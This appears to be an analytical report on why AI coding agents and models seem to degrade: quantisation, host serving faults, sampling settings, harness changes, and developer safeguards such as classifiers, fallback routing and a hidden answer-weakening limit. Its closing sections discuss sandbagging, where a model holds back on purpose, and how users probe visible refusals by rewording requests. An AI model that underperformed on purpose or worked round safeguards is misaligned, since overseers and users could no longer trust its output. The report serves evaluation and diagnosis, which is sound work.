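The losses from quantisation depend heavily on the task. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five open models with five quantisation methods on 9,700 examples. On average, scores fell by less than one percentage point with the two 8-bit methods and by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with the three 4-bit methods. When the models had to find facts in very long texts, the losses grew with the length of the text and were up to five times as large in languages other than English.

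Some results were far from the averages. On a multilingual search task, one 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised the score of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, by 0.6 points. Even an 8-bit version of the Llama model lost 11 points on questions about whole novels.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, lose most on hard problems when compressed. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compressed a small Qwen model to three bits with a common method. Its average score fell from 72.5% to 45.7% on six reasoning and coding tests, but only from 63.7% to 60.3% on three general tests. A 30-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on the reasoning tests with any of four 4-bit methods. Most of these tests had only 100 questions, so the small differences mean little.

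The compressed models also tended to write longer reasoning. At four bits, the average increase ranged from about 4% to 43%, depending on the model and method. In the 3-bit version of the small model, the average chain of thought on a set of simple programming problems grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that, across 28 combinations of model and compression, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the longest reasoning, with a correlation of 0.73. A customer can watch for this by logging token counts, but new weights could also lengthen the reasoning.

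A coding agent's behaviour may change even when its score stays steady. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 115 competition problems, three times each, at full precision and in two 4-bit versions. At full precision, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by running code and revising. One of its 4-bit versions solved none without running code and 25 by running code and revising, so the total only fell from 27 to 25. In another model, 4-bit compression replaced many crashes with wrong answers and timeouts.

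None of the agents lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but this is weak evidence that quantisation is harmless. The largest model's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with one quantisation method, and a test that treated each problem as a unit gave a p-value of 0.051. A larger set of problems might well have confirmed the loss.

### The same weights on different hosts

Companies that host the same open-weight model provide a natural experiment, since they start from the same published weights but serve them differently. *Forty Questions* (2026), which audited hosts available through OpenRouter, found that their declared precision ranged from 16 bits to 4, some declared none, and prices for a single model differed by up to a factor of thirty. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a host may also fine-tune or watermark the model, rewrite prompts or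 change the default settings.

An open model's scores can vary widely between hosts. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a 30-question mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its result probably reflects altered weights. Azure scored lower because its old version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3% with no change to the model.

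Epoch AI compared 15 hosts of another open model, GLM-4.6, on graduate-level science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the best scored around 80% and the worst below 40%. The causes it lists include empty or truncated responses, token limits lower than advertised and wrongly transmitted settings. Hosts also served newer models worse than established ones, so a score from the week of a release is a poor baseline for judging a later drop.

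The Chinese developer Moonshot AI started testing hosts itself after users complained about its Kimi K2 models. An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and measures how many of the resulting tool calls have a valid format. It also compares when the model calls a tool with when it does so on Moonshot's own API. With precision P, the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and recall R, the share of the official calls that the host made too, the measure of agreement is

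F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the September version of Kimi K2, repeated runs on the official API agreed on when to call a tool only 84% of the time on average, because sampling is random. Moonshot therefore accepts any host with agreement above 80%. In November 2025, every tool call at the host Groq had a valid format, but agreement with the official API was only 69.5%, which means the model was calling tools at the wrong moments. Agreement at Nebius was 50.6%, and the model made about half as many tool calls there as on the official API. At Together AI the timing was acceptable, but 28% of tool calls had an invalid format.

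vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how tool calls can fail even when a model's weights are good. When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, it made 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engineer suspected the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads. To test this, the engineer built the text by hand and sent it directly to the model, bypassing vLLM's template step, and most of the failures disappeared.

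The template step had been leaving out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. Another error inserted stray computer code wherever an earlier message was empty. After repairs, successful calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's API prevents these with software that restricts which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent. The official API's perfect format score was therefore partly due to this software, not just the weights. Several hosts scored within about four points of plain vLLM on valid format, which suggests that they also lacked this safeguard.

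Moonshot AI has since added tests for particular faults. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that a mathematics competition with very long answers can expose quantisation damage and memory errors that short tests miss, while two sets of image questions check how a host processes pictures. The verifier first checks that the host applies the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused a significant share of the odd scores users reported.

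### Swapping the snapshot and the server

The decisive test is to change the weights and the server separately. The investigator runs the old and new weights on a reference server, meaning one whose serving setup they have good reason to trust, and then on the production servers, using the same tasks, prompts and settings each time.

If the new snapshot scores 80% on the reference server and 70% in production, serving is at fault. If it scores 70% on both while the old snapshot scores 80% on both, the weights are at fault, though the new model may still have the skill and merely fail to use it, which further training can help to test. The results can also be mixed:

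| | Reference server | Production servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Old snapshot** | 80% | 79% |
| **New snapshot** | 81% | 70% |

Here the new weights work well on good machines, and the production servers run the old weights nearly as well as good machines do. The score drops sharply only when the new weights run on the production servers, an interaction of (70 − 81) − (79 − 80) = −10 points. This could happen if the new snapshot reasons at greater length and the production servers mishandle long outputs. Restoring the old snapshot would recover most of the score, but repairing the servers would recover all of it and keep the new model.

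The developer should check the reference server first. If the engineer with the 218 tool calls had used that first vLLM setup as a reference, the comparison would have made a working model look faulty. The server should reproduce an established score for the old snapshot, preferably on long inputs and tool calls as well as short questions. The developer can also compare hashes of the weight files on both sets of servers to confirm that they hold the same snapshot.

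Comparing a host with copies of the model whose precision was deliberately reduced can help show whether the host has compressed the model. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a trusted 16-bit copy, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. It ran the same comparison on 8-bit and 4-bit copies to show how hosts using those precisions should score. The hosts' scores varied substantially. A host that scores like the 4-bit copies has probably compressed the model, but some other difference in setup may explain its score, and a large difference from the trusted copy doesn't by itself mean worse answers.

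A test on an idle reference server can also miss a fault that appears only under load. Anthropic's compiler bug depended on the batch size, so running production software on an idle test machine might not have triggered it. The production half of the comparison has to use the real servers under normal traffic.

For a closed model, only the developer can fill in the whole table. A customer can still test the weights by running an older dated snapshot on today's servers, and test the serving by running the current snapshot on a second cloud platform. For an open-weight model, a customer can run the reference half of the table on a rented machine, as long as both snapshots are still available to download.

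## Separating the effects of settings, prompts and tools

If the weights and the servers are not at fault, the next possible cause to check is the request, including the settings, standing instructions and tools that the product adds to the user's words.

### Sampling settings and output limits

Temperature affects some models much more than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. Two scored about the same at every temperature. When they answered without reasoning, the other four did worse as the temperature rose. But one of those four, gpt-oss:20b, did better at higher temperatures when it had more room to reason.

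A low temperature can also make a damaged model repeat itself. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to two bits scored 60.6% at temperature zero and 65.0% at 0.6. It got stuck in loops in 28.8% of its answers at zero and 18.0% at 0.6. An investigator who tested only at zero could have blamed compression for all of the loss. Temperature made no real difference to an 8-billion-parameter version, which scored 16% to 17% at both settings.

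Some reported temperature effects are too small to distinguish from chance. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies between 29.5% and 32.1% at four temperatures and suggests that high temperatures make the reasoning less coherent. With 156 trials at each temperature, the highest and lowest accuracies differ by four correct answers.

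Many services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. They use either a top-p rule, which sets a probability threshold like the one on Anthropic's servers, or a top-k rule, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the first two. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first two total 91%, so the same rule also keeps the third. If that token is a mistake, the model makes it 9% of the time instead of never. A top-k of 2 would have excluded it at both temperatures.

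*Min-k Sampling* (2026) shows how much the cut-off can affect accuracy, though at a temperature of 10, which is too high for practical use. With top-p, a Llama model's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 74.02% at temperature 1 to zero at temperature 10. With the paper's own cut-off, accuracy at temperature 10 was still 73.62%.

A log of requests can miss sampling settings. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) and found that none of them sends sampling settings, so the provider's defaults apply. If the provider changes a default, the change won't appear in the logged requests. A test should set every value explicitly where the service allows it.

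The effect of an output limit, which caps the length of one response, depends on what the harness does when a response reaches it. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on 445 programming tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses. The limit cut off 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue.

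Liu and Han then reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the limit, twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). That is six or seven more tasks per run. The original gap was 35 to 41 tasks, so the limit may explain only a small part of it.

### Reasoning effort

In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that the effort setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it returns to the user. An agent at low effort can therefore look careless, as if it had stopped checking its work.

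Setting effort too low or too high can lower a score. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, too little effort leads to missed instructions and unfinished work. With too much, the model may reach a correct answer, then abandon it after further checking.

How much the effort setting matters depends on the rest of the setup. Latitude, a software vendor, ran a small bug-fixing benchmark 155 times across five effort levels and found that effort mattered only when the agent had no tests to run. An agent with tests can discover a careless mistake and try again. If this result holds more widely, benchmarks that supply tests will understate what users lose when a company lowers the default effort level. Liu and Han also turned thinking off in a small Qwen model. Its score fell by 11 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses. However,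 the benchmark had only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop amounts to just five tasks.

### Prompts, trimmed history and tools

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could change one at a time, so they could measure each part's effect separately. They ran four open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench.

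Trimming the history helped most when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window, 78.7% of untrimmed SWE-Bench attempts exceeded the limit and stopped. Trimming raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points at that size, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. A fault in trimming may therefore cause a large drop on long tasks without showing up on short ones.

Fan and colleagues found that the effect of removing tools and instructions depended on the model, so a prompt that suited the old snapshot may not suit the new one. When they removed the file and search tools and left only a command line, Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, while the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, rose from 65.8% to 69.4%. The smallest model kept calling the removed tools, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench attempts. Removing the instructions and tool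 for keeping a written plan cut that model's SWE-Bench score from 25.2% to 13.6%, but the other three models scored slightly higher without them.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) also found a large gain in a small context window. With a 20,480-token window, the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks when the harness shortened old tool results, compared with 43 when it kept the full history. The harness that shortened results also intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so shortening may not explain the whole gain.

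Harnesses change often, and many update automatically. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model weights, running each of 50 tasks twice per release. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend.

They attribute these swings to the harness because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. Even with that agreement, each release's average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the averages of 35 identical releases would typically spread over about ten points by chance. The observed spread of 16 points suggests that some releases really were better or worse, but it doesn't identify which ones. The differences in token use are clearer. One release solved 26% of tasks, the same share as the release before it, but used 52% more tokens after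 developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results. It had passed all the project's automated checks.

### Restoring one component at a time

An investigator starts by logging complete requests: the system prompt, tool definitions, conversation history, settings and headers, along with the harness version. A proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the service, can record these requests.

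The next step is to send stored requests from before and after the drop directly to the API, bypassing the product. Suppose the old requests used to produce an acceptable next step 80% of the time, and the product now manages 70% on the same tasks. Today's API could give three results:

| Old requests | New requests | Likely location of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | The contents of the request |
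| 70% | 70% | The served model |
| 80% | 80% | The product's handling of responses, or a fault that builds up over many turns |

If the cause is in the request or the harness, the investigator runs whole tasks with today's product, restoring one component at a time to its old version. Suppose today's product solves 70% of 500 tasks. With the old system prompt it solves 71%, with the old tool definitions 70%, and with the old history handling 79%. If 12% of tasks flip between passing and failing when the same setup is run twice, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from chance alone, so only the gain from the old history handling stands out. Putting the new history handling into the old product should then reproduce the drop. When several changes overlap, the gains from restoring each one separately may not add up to the whole drop.

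The control for restoring an old setting, prompt or tool is a rerun with nothing restored. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps between harnesses of 5.0 to 9.5 points for each of nine models and 39.2 points for a tenth. Liu and Han argue that such gaps are hard to interpret without reruns. On their 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness reversed a median of 13% of results, the same as rerunning the original harness. Changing the model reversed 26%.

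### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code in the spring of 2026 shows how hard this can be even with full access. Anthropic gives these dates for the three changes:

| Change | In force | Who it affected | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
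| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions on the same models after an idle hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

From 26 March to 7 April, a user could have had both of the first two problems, one of them or neither. Someone who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. If a fifth of sessions lost ten points, the average would fall by only two points, and users would report different symptoms. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

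The dates of complaints were also a poor guide. Fortune (2026) published its story about the backlash on 14 April, but none of the three changes was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code between the fix on 10 April and the new prompt on 16 April. People may have been describing earlier weeks, or still running a version with the bug. At that point, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was attributing the trouble to the lower default and to "adaptive thinking", a feature from February that lets the model decide how much to reason. His explanation did not include the deletion bug.

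The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. The service keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of a conversation's recent input so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. The cache expires after an idle hour, which makes resuming a long session slow and expensive, so Anthropic wanted to shorten the history at that point. The bug removed even the current turn's reasoning if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool.

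Trimming helped the agents that Lewis and Fan and colleagues tested, but those agents' harnesses mainly removed or summarised old tool results. An agent can reopen a file, but it can't look up why it made an edit once that reasoning is gone.

Because the bug altered the history with each request, the cache no longer matched, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Lower effort should have slowed usage, since it saves tokens. Reports of both worse work and faster usage were therefore evidence against the effort setting as the cause.

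Anthropic's tests missed the bug partly because it occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which the company calls a corner case. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger it. Such sessions may not be a corner case for programmers. Willison (2026) had eleven of them open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

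Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One was the change to how the program displayed thinking, which hid the bug in most sessions. The other changed how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company, so employees were testing a slightly different setup from the one customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anyone reproducing a fault should therefore copy the affected customer's experimental settings as well as the version number.

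Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. A test on one known bug can't measure how often the reviewer would raise false alarms.

The evidence on the length limit is a 3% drop found by ablation on one evaluation. At a flip rate of 12%, reliably detecting a three-point drop takes about 830 tasks, so a small test could easily have missed it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or repeated runs, and testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will turn up some drops by chance. Chance is less likely here because the same drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it may not cause a 3% drop in every prompt.

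Anthropic gives no such figure for the other two changes, so its report establishes three real faults but not how much of the decline each caused.

### What the Codex investigation found

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, after launching the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large cause.

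The team moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards. They tested two months of prompt changes and the web search option separately. They then compared the raw tokens that successive versions of the API had sent to the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which they judged harmless.

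OpenAI found several smaller problems. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them. When an edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which was risky if something interrupted it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made some answers switch language mid-sentence. Even if all of those sessions had failed because of the bug, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points, so the bug does not explain a general decline.

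Users' behaviour had also changed. More sessions were using compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. Evaluations confirmed that results get worse with each compaction. Suppose 80% of sessions succeed without compaction and 60% with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the average success rate falls from 78% to 74% without any new fault. Users were also connecting more outside tools, each of which adds a description to the request.

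A null result rules out only drops large enough for the test to detect. Tibo reports no scores or margins of error for the prompt and version tests, so readers can't tell whether those tests ruled out a drop of one point or of five. Liu and Han report a stronger null result. They compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on four models and found an average difference of 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. That rules out an average difference of two points, though individual models could still differ by more. A single run of 445 tasks would often miss a drop smaller than five points.

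The Codex result is good evidence against one large fault that affected most users throughout those weeks. It doesn't rule out small drops, or faults that occur only in an unusual state or an untested combination. Anthropic's early tests also found nothing, because they didn't recreate the conditions that produced its faults.

### Testing a product from outside

If a harness runs on the user's computer, a proxy may be able to capture the hidden prompt. If the company assembles the prompt on its servers, the user can still compare the product with the API by running the same tasks at regular intervals through both the product and a simple public harness that calls the API with fixed settings. mini-SWE-agent suits this because its prompt and tool definitions total only about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

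A change in the gap between the product's score and the API route's score is much more informative than a steady gap. If the product falls from 80% to 70% while the API route goes from 78% to 77%, the product probably caused about nine of the ten points lost.

If the company allows it, the user can also install an older release and compare it with the current one on the same day, using the same model. If the older release does better, the cause is probably in the program. If both do badly, the program could still be the cause, because the company may control some settings from its servers.

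Users can run more exact tests when they can see the settings. In March, a Claude Code user could have run the same tasks at medium and high effort. Without seeing the code, they could also have looked for the deletion bug by preparing pairs of identical half-finished sessions, then continuing one session in each pair immediately and the other after more than an hour. Worse results after the wait would have pointed to a problem with how idle sessions were handled.

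Logs of behaviour help too, as long as the product still records what the user wants to measure. Stella Laurenzo audited her Claude Code sessions and reported that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that a new setting hid the thinking from the screen and from stored transcripts without reducing it. He also acknowledged that adaptive thinking, the default since 9 February, would have had some effect. The transcripts alone couldn't show how much of the drop was hidden thinking and how much was reduced thinking.

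The audit also found that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. Hiding the thinking wouldn't change that count, though a shift in the kind of work could. If a prompt change added a length limit, the text between tool calls should suddenly become shorter that day.

A user can also add an instruction that counters the suspected one, but an improvement is by itself only weak evidence that the suspected instruction caused the drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said the length limit was still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits at once, and InfoQ treats the better output as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script's reminders to reread the source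 and check the work might improve output under any prompt. The user could test this by adding the same reminders to direct API requests with and without the length limit. If the reminders help only when the limit is present, they are probably undoing its effect.

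## Recognising limits the developer imposed

Some drops are deliberate. A developer that thinks its model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may block certain requests, send them to a weaker model, or weaken the answers. An investigator should therefore check whether the failed tasks share a subject that the developer has a reason to restrict.

### How each limit looks from outside

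| Limit | What the evaluator receives | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Text in which the model declines | The answer itself |
| Blocking classifier | An error or an empty response | A refusal reason or error code |
| Fallback routing | An answer from another model | A notice, the model field or a log |
| Hidden weakening | A worse answer from the expected model | Possibly nowhere |

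A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it occurs wherever the model runs. The developer can switch the other three limits on or off without retraining the whole model, so a score can change overnight.

A limit can take effect partway through a task. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all of Claude Fable 5's traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on browser software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. An evaluator who saves only the final result could mistake such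 a refusal for the agent giving up.

Classifiers also block harmless work. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for it because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA and MMLU Pro, which test academic knowledge, among the benchmarks most affected by refusals. An investigator therefore can't rule out a limit just because the failed tasks look harmless.

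When used through the API, Fable 5 falls back only if the customer turns fallback on, so an evaluator who tests through an app one month and the API the next could record a drop even if Anthropic has changed nothing.

### Counting refusals apart from failures

The evaluator should record, for each attempt, whether the expected model did all the work, it refused, or another model did some of the work. The evaluator may have to search for this information. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer.

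With those records, one test run can produce several scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, 23 of which needed help from a fallback model. The score was 85.02% with that help and 79.03% when Vals AI counted all 23 as failures. These percentages imply 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 assisted attempts succeeded.

| Way of counting | Successes | Score |
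|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers count | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Fallback answers count as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Only attempts without fallback | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

A customer would get about 85% with fallback and about 79% without it. The 86.5% is the model's score on work the classifiers let through. It may not match the model's score without safeguards, because the 23 flagged attempts may have been harder or easier than the rest. If Fable 5.1 had finished all 23 itself, it would have scored between 79.0% (if it failed them all) and 87.6% (if it succeeded at them all).

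Leaving out refused tasks can change which model looks better. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead unless it had done badly on those 26 tasks.

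An evaluator can find out how much of a drop comes from refusals by checking how many of the refused tasks the system used to solve. Suppose the coding agent that fell from 400 solved tasks to 350 now refuses 60 of the 500, 45 of which it used to solve. On the other 440 tasks, its successes fell from 355 to 350. Refusals then account for 45 of the 50 lost successes, and the remaining five could easily be chance. If a fallback model instead answered the 60 tasks and solved 30, rerouting would account for only 15 lost successes.

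Averages over many subjects can hide a limit. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell by almost 38 points, but its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Published fallback rates are hard to compare because they use different units. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5, and cited Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. A task flagged near its end may add few fallback tokens, so the 8% and 4% figures don't show that the rate halved.

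### GPT-5.3-Codex and the model field

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 as the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that it might route requests with signs of elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2, an older model. It had not yet added notices throughout Codex to tell users when this happened.

A week later, a user found that Codex had become slower and felt different during the afternoon. They turned on detailed logging and posted the result in *Ask HN* (2026). The model field in the log contained gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, although the user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. They later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after an identity check that was supposed to restore access.

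Some of the people affected were not doing anything risky. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that the company's classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects users' reports of false flags from later months, including one about routine changes to a user interface. These reports show that errors happened, but not how often.

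Vaughan also explains that repeated flags can cause OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. The drop then affects all subjects, so it no longer looks like a limit on one topic. Running the same tasks from a colleague's account can help distinguish this from a serving fault or new weights, which would probably affect both accounts.

OpenAI's launch figures suggest how much performance an account would lose if all of its requests went to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.2%, a difference of about 15 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, they scored 56.8% and 55.6%, a difference of about one point, which a test of ordinary size would miss.

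Vaughan suggests sending a trivial request and reading the model field in the response. This can reveal that OpenAI is rerouting the whole account, but a harmless request won't trigger a limit that applies only to flagged requests. Logging the field for every response is safer.

OpenAI has since changed how its safeguards work. On its help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an additional check that delays a flagged response, then releases or withholds it. The check doesn't silently switch models, though the user can choose to retry with a weaker one. The delay could still lower a score if the harness has a time limit.

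Running security benchmarks last reduces the risk that they cause unrelated benchmarks to fail. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious API traffic can produce the error code cyber_policy, and enough of it can lead OpenAI to suspend a whole organisation's access to the affected models.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

The model field would not have revealed the limit that Anthropic described in its first system card for Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the passage. It concerned requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without any notice. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

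- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is about three requests in 10,000. A general benchmark might therefore contain no affected requests, though one about training language models could contain hundreds.

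The limit was meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the limit because users can probe a visible one. Someone who sees each refusal can keep changing the request until it gets through, so a visible limit has to be robust, and a robust limit takes time to build. The company said a hidden limit could be narrower, which would allow an earlier release with very few false positives. This is a plausible engineering argument, but the secrecy kept users from noticing and reporting false positives, so outsiders had no good way to check the claim.

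Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods and the classifier flags only one of the requests, the weakened code could make the better method look worse, and the researcher might publish the wrong conclusion. An evaluator has a similar problem, because a weakened answer looks like any other and can't be excluded the way a visible refusal can.

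Other critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, or, through the API, Anthropic would refuse them and give a reason. The company kept the restriction and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also served national security by making it harder for foreign adversaries to improve their chips with Claude.

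According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A hidden limit can therefore look like a serving fault or damaged weights.

### Telling a hidden limit from a model that holds back

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the Fable 5 safeguard "deliberately triggered sandbagging". It also points out a conflict with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave and asks it to be open about any failure to help fully. The developer decided to weaken the answer through a hidden limit, whereas in strategic underperformance the model itself decides to. The distinction can be unclear, because a modified prompt could tell the model to give a poor answer, and the model would then be holding back on the developer's orders.

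Scores alone can't show whether the developer has limited a system or the model is holding back. Suppose a system still solves 80% of ordinary programming tasks, but its success on tasks about training language models has fallen from 80% to 50%. Either a hidden limit triggered by that subject or a model that holds back on it would produce this pattern. If rewording the tasks to disguise the subject restored the score, that would be evidence against a loss of skill. It wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, because either a classifier or the model itself could have reacted to the old wording.

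Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and then released it again with more safeguards. *Fable 5 is back*, by Mercor, a company that tests AI systems on professional work, reports that success at integration tasks barely changed, from 61.33% to 59.33%, but success at observability tasks, which involve finding faults from a running system's records, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Mercor blames the added safeguards but also suggests that the new release struggles with diagnosis. If classifiers flagged the observability tasks, the model may be as good at diagnosis as before. Counting refusals and fallbacks among the tasks that only the new release failed would help decide between these explanations.

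Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish a limit the developer imposed from a model that is holding back. The easiest to obtain is the developer's disclosure. The developer disclosed the Fable 5 limit in the first system card, before any outside test revealed it. However, a disclosure shows only that a limit exists, not that it caused a particular drop. The lack of a disclosure is weak evidence that there is no limit, because Forethought notes that a developer could apply a secret change to very few users and withdraw it quickly. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use such undisclosed changes, and to apply their published standards of behaviour to the whole deployed system as well as the model.

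Response metadata, such as a refusal reason or an unexpected model name, can link individual failures to a limit. If most of the tasks the system now fails have such a record, strategic underperformance can explain little of the drop. Metadata that shows no sign of a limit doesn't rule one out, since the provider decides what to record.

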